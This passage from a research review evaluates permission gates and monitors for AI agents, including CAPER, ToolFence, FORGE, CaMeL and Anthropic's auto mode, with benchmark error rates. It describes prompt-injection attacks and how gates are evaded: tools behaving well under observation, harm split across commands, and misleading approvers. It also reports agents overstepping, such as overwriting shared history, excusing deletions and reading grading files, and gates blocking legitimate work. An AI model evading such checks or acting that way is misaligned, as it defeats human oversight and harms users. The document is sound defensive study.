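Having a model predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to was a poor substitute. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including all the compiled ones, which the model could not read. It even blocked 46% of the twins that consisted of a single readable script. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. A stronger model might predict the effects of readable code better, but it would still have trouble with a program it could not read.

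Harm unexpectedly rose from 1.0% to 7.8% when the approver received the dialogue as well as the observed effects. Each version ran only once, so this difference of seven tasks may be partly chance. The dialogue might also have given the approver reasons to excuse the damage. Zhong and colleagues saw an agent excuse damage in their own tests. It noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and treated the deletion as a normal part of deployment.

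The success of the version with only the command and its effects also depends on how the researchers built the test. Every harmful tool damages a file that the user never mentioned, and no twin does, so the approver can usually recognise the damage without knowing the request. In ordinary work, a user may want a source folder deleted, so the approver would need the request to tell whether the deletion is correct or harmful.

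Good evidence also does not make up for a weak approver model. With a weaker model, adding the observed effects to the full dialogue cut the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. This model could use the observed effects to clear harmless commands but not to recognise harmful ones.

Some effects are hard to judge without content. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed text from the reports, the number of tasks that ended in harm rose from 3 to 10 for overwriting but hardly changed for deletion. A deleted file is obvious from a list of effects, but an overwritten file appears only as a change in file size, which could equally come from a normal edit.

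The salary email is the reverse of the `make` example, because its effects could look the same as the invoice email's. A gate that has to catch both the salary email and the `make` command needs to see both the content and the effects of a request.

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) took actions from existing benchmarks and used software to rewrite each one as Python code and as a shell command, keeping the user's request, the history and the effect the same. On AgentDojo, the shell version raised the false-positive rate of four of five specialised guard models by 21 to 47 percentage points, so those guards were partly judging the form of the request. For leading general-purpose models, no error rate moved by more than 3.4 points. A better model can therefore solve this problem, but not the problem of the safe twins, where the text of the command does not contain the missing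 fact.

Bühler and colleagues provide separate evidence that recorded effects are useful. Their security checks flagged four of five categories of attack without false alerts. The recordings also revealed behavior that a gate checking only the finished work would have missed. Among runs in which the agent passed every test of its work, 18% included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent had read the files used to grade it.

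### When the judgement happens, and who makes it

An agent can also review the effects of its own commands. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, holds back an agent's changes to files until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent what changed and lets the agent undo those changes. In the researchers' own 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent undid the damage in 8 and accepted it in 3, though the user could still have rejected it.

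Wu and colleagues ran the same approach on their 102 harmful tasks, and 35.3% ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under CAPER. Harm occurred in only 3 of the 66 runs in which the agent undid at least one command, but in 33 of the 36 in which it undid none. This scoring is harsh on YoloFS because it counts damage that a careful user could still reject at the final review. But the user would have to notice the damage, and the agent that had just accepted it would be unlikely to point it out.

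Delay can make harm permanent. On *SABER*, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, slightly more than with no gate. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can take back a password once it has been sent. CAPER avoids this by keeping the container's network off, even for commands that the approver allows.

That protection also stops a command from reaching any outside service it needs. CAPER can restore files inside its container, but it cannot undo an email, a payment or a change to a remote database. If a command could reach such a service during the trial run, any harm would be done before the approver saw the report. Wu and colleagues therefore say that any real deployment must isolate the trial run, for example by sending its traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder. The report would then show what the agent tried to send and where, but not how the real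 service would have responded. The approver would still have to predict the effects that matter most for tools like email and payments.

CAPER also judges only shell commands. If the agent overwrites a settings file with a separate editing tool, its built-in gate must judge that edit from the call alone. Wu and colleagues consider this less serious because the call shows what the edit will change.

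A single trial run may be unrepresentative too, since a tool's behaviour can depend on the time, chance or its surroundings. An attacker who knew about CAPER could therefore make a tool behave well under observation or do its damage later. The attacker could also try to mislead the approver with text in the report, or spread the harm over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the gate, so the 7.8% may be much too low for a determined attacker. The benchmarks also leave out much of a real company's environment. *SABER* uses simulated network services, and its containers do not fully reproduce cloud permissions, shared accounts or company policies.

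## Benchmarks of rule-based gates that track where data came from

A trial run can show what a command does to files, but it can't safely send a real email or payment, so a gate has to judge those actions before the tool runs. Trusted software can record facts about the request that the agent can't falsify, and the gate can apply a fixed rule to those facts. The rule may check only the tool's name, or it may also check the values of the arguments, where each value came from, and what happened earlier in the session.

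Several of the published tests use AgentDojo, the suite Ray also used. It has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and 27 attacker goals. In an attacked run, a tool's output contains planted text meant to redirect the agent towards one of those goals. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and task completion is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's task.

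### Rules about the tool's name

In tool filtering, a language model reads the user's request before work begins and lists the tools the task needs. The agent can use only those tools. For the accountant's email, the list might contain file search, file reading and email. A sentence planted in an invoice could not make the agent pay a bill, but could still make it email somebody else.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested tool filtering with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran five rounds, each with 97 attack-free and 949 attacked runs. In the main comparison, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. Filtering reduced attack success from 14.1% to 3.1%, and completion of attack-free tasks fell from 83.7% to 73.4%.

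Part of the filter's success comes from the kind of attacks in AgentDojo. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's 629 pairings of a task with an attack. In 524 of them, the attack needs a tool that the user's task does not. In 85, the attack needs only the task's own tools, used with, for example, a different recipient or file. The other 20 involve no comparable tool call. A perfect list of allowed tool names would stop all 524 but none of the 85. It would do worse on the banking tasks, where the attack reuses the task's own tools in 42 of 144 pairings.

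Filtering also reduces task completion more with some models than with others. When Li and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-max, completion of attack-free tasks fell from 66.3% to 48.3%, a much larger drop than with GPT-4o.

### Rules about argument values

Pre-action authorization, as in the Open Agent Passport, adds limits on argument values. Before applying them, the gate checks that the agent's credential is active, that it covers the requested type of action, and that a policy exists for that type. If any check fails, it refuses the call.

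Uchibeke tested this design in a public contest where people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, which had high limits and allowed any recipient, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

At the hardest level, the agent had no permitted actions and a limit of $0, so the gate would have refused legitimate transfers too. The result is good evidence that none of the contestants got around the gate, but it doesn't show how well realistic limits separate fraud from ordinary payments or how much work they would block.

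Progent, first released in 2025 and last revised in May 2026, also controls an agent's privileges call by call. According to *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), Progent can classify a change to its rules on tool arguments as narrowing or expanding what the agent may do. Palumbo and colleagues list it among systems whose rules don't track how earlier events influenced a call. Such a rule can restrict email to approved addresses, but it makes the same decision whether the address came from the owner or from a planted sentence.

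### Marking where each value came from

Li and colleagues' gate, ToolFence, can label each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model.

Suppose the owner again asks the agent to email the March invoices to the accountant. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate language model turns the request into a rule. It sees only the request and a vetted description of the tools, so an incoming invoice cannot influence it. The rule might permit one email, with these conditions:

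| Argument | Permitted origin | Mark on the agent's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The owner's request or the firm's address book | Tool: address book |
| Attachment | A search of the invoice folder | Tool: invoice search |
| Message text | Any | Model |

The agent looks up the address and searches the folder, and the runtime records both results. When the agent proposes the email, the runtime compares each argument with its records. It marks a value "user" if the value appears word for word in the owner's request, and marks a value copied from a tool's output with that tool's name. It marks anything else "model". The gate then checks the marks against the rule and, in this case, allows the email.

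If the agent had taken the recipient's address from the text of an invoice, the mark would show which tool read the invoice, and the gate would block the request. It would also block a request with an address the model had made up. The invoice's persuasiveness would not affect the decision, because the gate does not interpret the text.

The salary email would still pass if somebody had saved the salaries in the invoice folder, because every mark would be correct.

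Marks can also be assigned without matching text. In Agenra, a policy language and gate developed by Shivakumar and colleagues, the agent refers to each stored result by an identifier instead of copying it. The gate retrieves the value and can trace it to the call that produced it, so identical text from a different source does not qualify.

### One label for the session or one for each argument

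A simpler design labels everything the agent has read so far as a single unit. FIDES, published in 2025, labels information by whether it is trusted and whether it is confidential. Under its policy, the gate refuses every consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted material, and confidential information may go only to destinations cleared to receive it.

Like Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file, the first rule would also stop harmless emails. After reading an invoice from another company, the agent could not email anyone, even at an address the owner had typed.

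Palumbo and colleagues compared this policy with one that checks individual arguments, running both in their gate, FORGE. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which earlier events could have influenced each later one. The argument policy allows an email if the recipient appears in the user's request or in trusted records, even when untrusted text could have influenced the email.

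Other rules cover actions without a recipient. The user must have requested the type of effect, so naming a file is not permission to delete it. If the user asks to delete the largest file, the gate identifies it from the file list and compares it with the agent's choice. After a deletion, the next file becomes the largest, so another rule refuses the call if any file list from the session has a different largest file.

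The table gives the results on AgentDojo, with the reminder switched on in every row.

| Gate | Attack-free tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Attack success, not counting blocked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| One label per session (FIDES policy) | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
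| Checks on each argument (FORGE) | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

AgentDojo counts one attack as successful if the agent attempts the calls, even if the gate blocks them all. The last column corrects for this.

Checking each argument nearly doubled task completion compared with using one label per session, and it stopped about as many attacks. This is strong evidence against using a single label for an ordinary agent, but weaker evidence against FIDES as a whole, because Palumbo and colleagues tested the FIDES policy with AgentDojo's standard agent. The full FIDES design can hide tool results from the model that plans the work and reveal them selectively, which may keep the model's context trusted for longer.

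The choice between argument checks and the tool filter is closer. The argument checks stopped about three more of every 100 attacks than the filter did, but lost about 11 more of every 100 ordinary tasks. For an agent that can do little damage, the filter may be the better choice. A firm whose agent makes payments should put little weight on the filter's 3.1%, because the filter cannot detect a changed payee.

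### Planning before reading

CaMeL, also published in 2025, protects the plan as well as the data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "find the accountant's address, find the March invoices, send them". A restricted interpreter runs the program. A second model, which has no control over the plan, turns untrusted text into structured values. Each value has tags that record its source and who may read it.

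A sentence planted in an invoice therefore cannot add a step to the program. It might still change a value that the second model extracts, and the tags are meant to keep that value from ending up in the wrong place.

ToolFence lets the agent work as usual, with the model choosing each step after seeing the last result. If the agent needs a step that the original rule omitted, another language model decides whether the user's request justifies it. An approved step gets its own conditions on arguments, timing and number of uses.

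Li and colleagues ran both systems on four benchmarks. AgentDojo plants text in tool outputs. ASB, with 800 cases in this test, also plants it in the agent's stored memory. MCPTox has 150 cases with hostile tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads its attacks over several records that the agent meets during a long task. These are the results with Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Attack success: no gate | CaMeL | ToolFence | Attack-free tasks completed: no gate | CaMeL | ToolFence |
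|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 61.1% |

On all four benchmarks, agents under attack completed more tasks with ToolFence than with no gate. On AgentLAB, for example, completion rose from 35.1% to 50.3%. After a refusal, the agent can return to the user's task instead of carrying out the attacker's.

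ToolFence was also much faster than CaMeL. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time was 6.3 seconds with no gate, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. CaMeL is slower because it has to write, run and sometimes rewrite a program.

ToolFence's developers ran these tests themselves, and the version of CaMeL they tested was their own adaptation. The attacks did not adapt to ToolFence. AgentLAB's had been optimised against a different model and then left unchanged. The zero on AgentDojo is good evidence that ToolFence stops known attacks, but an attacker who studied the gate might do better.

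In a further test with Llama 3.3 on ASB, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with no gate and 5.1% of the time with the full system. When Li and colleagues removed only the checks on sensitive arguments, the attack success rate rose to 24.0%, while task completion hardly changed.

### Rules about the session's history

Even a call with correct arguments can be harmful if the agent repeats it or makes it too early. Agenra's main example is an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to one person, Alice, at most once. The gate requires her address to come from a designated directory and the text to come from a tool that removes the private parts. It counts the one permitted send as used before the email tool runs, so a failed attempt also counts. This prevents accidental duplicates but can block a legitimate retry.

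Shivakumar and colleagues tested agents with an earlier version of Agenra that lacked the rule about the text's origin. With no gate, an agent using a Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and one using a Hermes model sent it in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither sent it. A simpler gate, hand-written for this task, did equally well. With or without a gate, the Qwen agent completed the task in only 5 of the 20 runs and the Hermes agent in only 10, so the attacks disrupted their work even when the raw report wasn't sent.

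The researchers also ran attacks on GitHub tasks with three configurations of newer Claude models. All 18 attacks on each configuration failed even without a gate, so these runs could not show any benefit from adding one. As models get better at resisting standard attacks, researchers will need harder ones to measure how much a gate helps.

For ToolFence, Li and colleagues measured what each layer of rules adds, using 285 unauthorised and 227 legitimate proposals. The figures show how many unauthorised proposals remained after each layer:

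| Rules in force | Unauthorised proposals allowed |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 254 of 285 |
| Plus origin of the arguments | 231 of 285 |
| Plus stage of the task | 118 of 285 |
| Plus number of uses | 5 of 285 |

None of the layers blocked a legitimate proposal. The large gains from the last two layers partly reflect the test's design, since the researchers added proposals that came at the wrong stage or reused a spent permission. The table is therefore better evidence that each layer catches problems the others miss than of how common each problem is.

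A gate can also use history to check for required approvals. Palumbo and colleagues tested a team of agents that looks up drug safety data, in which each agent session needs a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. With instructions alone, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they still attempted 40, but the gate blocked every one. Each refusal told the agent how to get approval so that it could try again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it.

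### Ignoring what the model claims

An agent may also be allowed to hold a value but not to send it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, then asked them to draft a product offer. In most sessions, an untrusted memo claimed that these details were required. The models put at least one of the details into the tool's arguments in 60 of 120 sessions, including 40 of the 90 whose instructions restricted the use of personal data and 8 of the 30 with the strictest wording.

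The monitor that Dong and colleagues propose ignores all such claims of authority, whether they appear in a document or in the model's own arguments. It takes the purpose of the task from the system's records, and the destination and permitted fields from the tool's registration. It then searches the arguments for protected values and checks whether each may go to that field and destination for that purpose. It can also recognise registered conversions of these values, such as the label "premium" for an income of $175,000.

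The published test used 12 recorded sessions. In one check, the monitor blocked all 12 prohibited calls. In another, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three authorised ones. This confirms that the monitor follows its rules on simple cases, but the sample is far too small to give a useful error rate. The monitor does not recognise paraphrases or unregistered conversions.

### How much content these gates read

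Some of these gates do read content. The monitor from Dong and colleagues searches every argument for protected values. FORGE inspects web addresses for signs that they carry private data, and some of its policies examine content more closely. In one demonstration, a manager asks an assistant whether a colleague is free. A language model reads the draft reply and blocks it because it mentions a doctor's appointment, and a second draft gives only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a missed detail would be a privacy breach, and they leave open the question of how often the check errs under attack.

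Labels can depend on content too. In Agenra, text counts as public because it came from a tool that is supposed to remove the private parts. The gate does not check this and relies on whoever wrote the tool to have handled the content correctly.

ToolFence uses a language model both to write the original rule and to review missing steps. When Li and colleagues switched off these reviews in the test with Llama 3.3, attack success barely changed, from 5.1% to 4.8%, but task completion fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. Having a model judge every call, without the fixed rules, let 7.0% of attacks succeed and required about three times as many model reviews. In this test, the fixed rules provided most of the protection, and the model's reviews mainly let legitimate work continue.

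It is more useful to distinguish gates by which text they interpret. When ToolFence's model reviews a missing step, it receives the user's request and the types of argument the step needs, but not the argument values. An attacker who controls an invoice therefore cannot pass text directly to the model. A reviewer that reads the invoice gets more information, but it also reads the attacker's text.

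### What the rules still miss

The rules a gate enforces can be written incorrectly. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into formal rules five times. Every version agreed with a model acting as judge on all the decisions recorded during its construction. On three new tasks, however, success ranged from 67% to 100%, while rules written by hand reached 100%. Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation, mainly because they required an accepted reason for every cancellation, while the airline required one only for insurance claims.

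A missing rule can let an attack through. In three AgentDojo runs without the reminder, FORGE allowed a hotel booking that served the attacker. The user had set a maximum price and asked for the best-rated hotel, but no rule checked either condition.

Changing a rule can block an intended action and permit an unintended one. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a gate that applies the first permission that fits a request. In their example, the first permission allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. Suppose an administrator extends the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the first permission, so the agent can delete A again under the second but can no longer delete B. The researchers built a checker for such changes and tested it on 51 that they had written. It certified all 21 that kept every intended workflow working and none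 of the 30 that broke one. A change that keeps every workflow working can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on report emails from one to two breaks no workflow but permits a second send.

A permitted recipient can also receive the wrong facts. ToolFence lets the model write any argument that its rules don't treat as sensitive, and this usually has to include an email's text. Planted text could therefore change the invoice details in an email without changing its recipient. In the Agenra trials, five recorded emails had text from the wrong source and would have passed the original rules. A new rule about the text's origin blocked all five. That rule would still have allowed an attacker's text that had gone through the approved tool, so the researchers wrote another that also traces the tool's input.

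The user is also a permitted recipient. With the reminder on, attacks still succeeded against FORGE's argument checks in ten of 4,745 attacked runs. All ten made the agent recommend an attacker's hotel in its final answer. No tool call took place, so the gate had nothing to check.

Hostile text can also come from a source that the rules trust. If someone tampers with the directory in the Agenra example, the gate will apply its rule correctly and the report will go to the wrong address. All five unauthorised proposals that passed every ToolFence layer came from one task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, so the number was accurately marked "user". On AgentLAB, where 29.4% of attacks succeeded, false records made harmful steps look necessary for the task, and the reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

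The gate can also block work when nobody is attacking the agent. In FORGE's tests with the reminder on, the argument checks refused at least one call in 151 of 485 attack-free runs, and the agent finished the task in only 36 of those. With one label per session, the gate refused calls in 287 runs, and the agent finished the task in 10 of them. Some of the refused calls may have been the agent's own mistakes.

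An agent can sometimes still complete its task after a gate refuses a request. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on 164 simulated customer service tasks in which the agent had to follow a company's rules. Averaged over three models, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The agent could correct a forbidden booking or refund after the gate explained the problem. The airline rules relied partly on content, such as the customer's stated reason for cancelling.

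## Tests and records of reviewers that read the request

Fixed rules work best when harm depends on facts such as the payee or the number of emails sent. But a person or a language model has to read the request to judge whether the text of an email, or a command that could do almost anything, goes beyond what the user wanted. The best-documented reviewer of this kind is auto mode, the gate in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic has published auto mode's design and several sets of error rates, and outside researchers have also tested it.

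### How auto mode decides

Anthropic sorts the agent's tool calls into three tiers:

| Tier | Calls | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read-only tools, and calls that the user's own rules always allow | Run without review |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project | Run without review |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere | A classifier decides |

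The tiers depend on the tool, the file's location and the user's settings, so a metadata rule determines which requests the classifier reads. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because reviewing them would delay routine programming and users can check them later in the project's version history. Auto mode also suspends some of the user's own rules, such as the common one that lets the agent run any Python program without asking, because under that rule the classifier would never see the commands that could do the most damage.

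The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Its instructions for the quick first check are to block when in doubt. The second check reviews the same material with written reasoning.

The instructions also tell the classifier to judge what a command would do, however harmless it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script, which it can read in the earlier tool call. It can't do this for a script that was already in the project. This helps explain why, in the test by Wu and colleagues, auto mode with a substituted classifier model blocked harmful commands and their safe counterparts equally often.

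More than twenty rules list what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, sending internal data outside or switching off security logs. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

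A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them. If a web page or file seems to contain instructions meant to redirect the agent, the scanner adds a warning and passes the text on. A prompt injection therefore succeeds only if the agent follows it despite any warning and the classifier, which hasn't seen the injected text, accepts the resulting tool call.

Claude Code can also delegate part of a task to a second agent. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorised, even one the user never approved. The classifier therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it can still compare it with what the user wrote. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the agent did, in case something the agent read redirected it. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage,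 it only adds a warning to the results.

According to Anthropic's product documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, some fixed rules still apply in auto mode. For example, auto mode never approves a recognised attempt to delete certain critical folders, whatever the classifier would have decided.

### Error rates on three sets of calls

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the quick check alone and for the full classifier:

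| Test set | Type of error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | Harmful calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared some harmful calls that the quick check had caught.

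The 17% miss rate is the most relevant, because those 52 actions came from an agent trying to help with real work. It is also the least precise, because with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also be more likely to miss.

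If one call in 1,000 were harmful, only about one blocked call in six would be harmful, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Auto mode can tolerate this because a wrong block usually makes the agent try once more instead of ending the session.

Given the 17% figure, Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all checks, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully.

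### Which text helps a reviewer

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's explanations and the tools' results to the classifier's input, and performance on the real oversteps got worse. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the decision with its own account of events. This explanation is plausible and fits Ray's point that only an ideal decider is sure not to suffer from extra information. But Anthropic gave no figures for this comparison, and on a test set of 52 cases a small difference could be due to chance.

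A version of the classifier that received only the tool calls let through the fewest harmful actions. It also blocked actions users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't tell a deletion the user had requested from one the agent had thought of. Adding the user's messages made the classifier more permissive, so it correctly allowed actions the user had authorised but also wrongly allowed some that the messages only seemed to authorise.

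### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the history of the shared code. The classifier detects the overwriting but treats the user's words as permission for it. In another, the user approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treats that approval as covering the new action too. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

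The accountant's email could raise the same problem. Suppose the owner had written, "Send the accountant everything she needs for March." A reviewer that opened the attachment would see that it contained salaries, but it couldn't tell from the file whether "everything she needs" included them. It might find the answer in the firm's contract with the accountant, or it could ask the owner.

Anthropic's classifier no longer decides whether a user has consented to sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that the classifier should never approve this, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This prevents the classifier from allowing a leak because it wrongly thinks the user agreed to it, but it also blocks disclosures that the user has every right to make.

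### A stress test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) also studied consent in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they might cover, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or one in active use.

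For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's jobs with that ticket number. Other jobs had very similar names, and the agent was supposed to leave them alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests under auto mode in isolated containers, with simulated tools. Claude Opus then judged every action that changed something, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

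| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The edits in the last row made up 36.8% of all the actions. In the simulated projects, a file listed the jobs or stored files, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited that file directly. Auto mode treats this as an ordinary edit inside the project, so it didn't send the edit to the classifier. The agent had used the tool that was available and wasn't trying to avoid review. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer, but by default it reviews only requests to act outside the project's workspace.

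The 36.8% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because in most projects changing a local file doesn't cancel anyone's job. The gap matters most where project files control real systems, as they do at companies that keep their server configuration with their code.

Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so on this test it did no better than a gate that blocks at random. However, the agent sometimes retried a blocked command in smaller parts, and each retry counted as a separate action, which inflated the number of false positives.

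One likely reason is that the classifier's input often lacked the facts that separated safe actions from unsafe ones. For example, a command that cancels a job includes the job's name but not its owner. The agent could look up the owner, but the answer would arrive as a tool result, which auto mode withholds from the classifier. A reviewer can therefore read the whole command and still lack the metadata it needs to judge the action.

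Without those facts, the classifier seems to have judged actions by how risky they looked. It allowed 94.4% of the unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request could cover a wide range of targets, although Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. On systems in active use, the share of unsafe actions it allowed fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

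Auto mode still did slightly more good than harm overall. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with it and 29.7% without it. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped unauthorised restarts of systems in active use.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. They also ran each request only once, with one model, on the April 2026 version of auto mode. The test is good evidence that the classifier was weak at working out which of several similar targets a user meant, but it doesn't show how often that situation comes up.

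### People reviewing commands

Before auto mode, Claude Code relied on its users to approve most commands. Anthropic measured how well people do this in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, published in August 2026. The testers worked on programming tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Once per session, Anthropic replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

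The published figures are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89.0%. If a tester had checked whatever auto mode allowed, the tester would have caught only six more dangerous commands, raising the total to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the ones it caught.

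People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, where people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because the code wasn't theirs and no real database was at risk. Someone looking after their own company's systems might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the bias could go either way. It would have to be very large to account for the difference between 14% and 89%.

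The larger limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous. The classifier mainly had to recognise danger, which it does well, and rarely had to decide whether an ambiguous request covered a risky action. On the ambiguous requests in the stress test, it blocked only 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed. The experiment also has no published false-positive rate for either the testers or auto mode. It provides strong evidence that auto mode catches obvious danger better than a tired person does, but only weak evidence about which of them better understands what a user wants. Users know what they meant, which is an advantage the testers' task didn't measure.

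### Records from ordinary use

Production records cover real work, but they are harder to interpret than the experiment because users are not randomly assigned to modes and nobody knows for certain which commands were dangerous.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object to some things. But people reject plans for many reasons other than danger, such as wanting a different design.

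Users' settings are better evidence that frequent prompts wear people down. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is hardly any review.

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least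 as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

The difference is in the direction expected from the experiment, but selection could explain some or all of it. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and auto mode for long tasks. Users who follow this advice do their riskiest work under manual approval, so those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally good at preventing it. Selection could also have the opposite effect, because cautious users may prefer to approve each step themselves.

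The safety system may also flag the two kinds of session at different rates. Suppose it flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. By Anthropic's percentages, it would then have found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. These flagging rates are invented, but the comparison can't show which mode is safer per session without the real ones.

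Counts of blocked calls have a similar weakness. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful there. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed calls would include a block even if the agent never did anything harmful. Someone would have to check the blocked calls to find out how many should have been blocked.

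### Tests with planted instructions

Most of the evidence so far concerns agents that overstep or make mistakes. To test prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios in which hostile text could lead an agent to leak data, commit fraud or help steal a password, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

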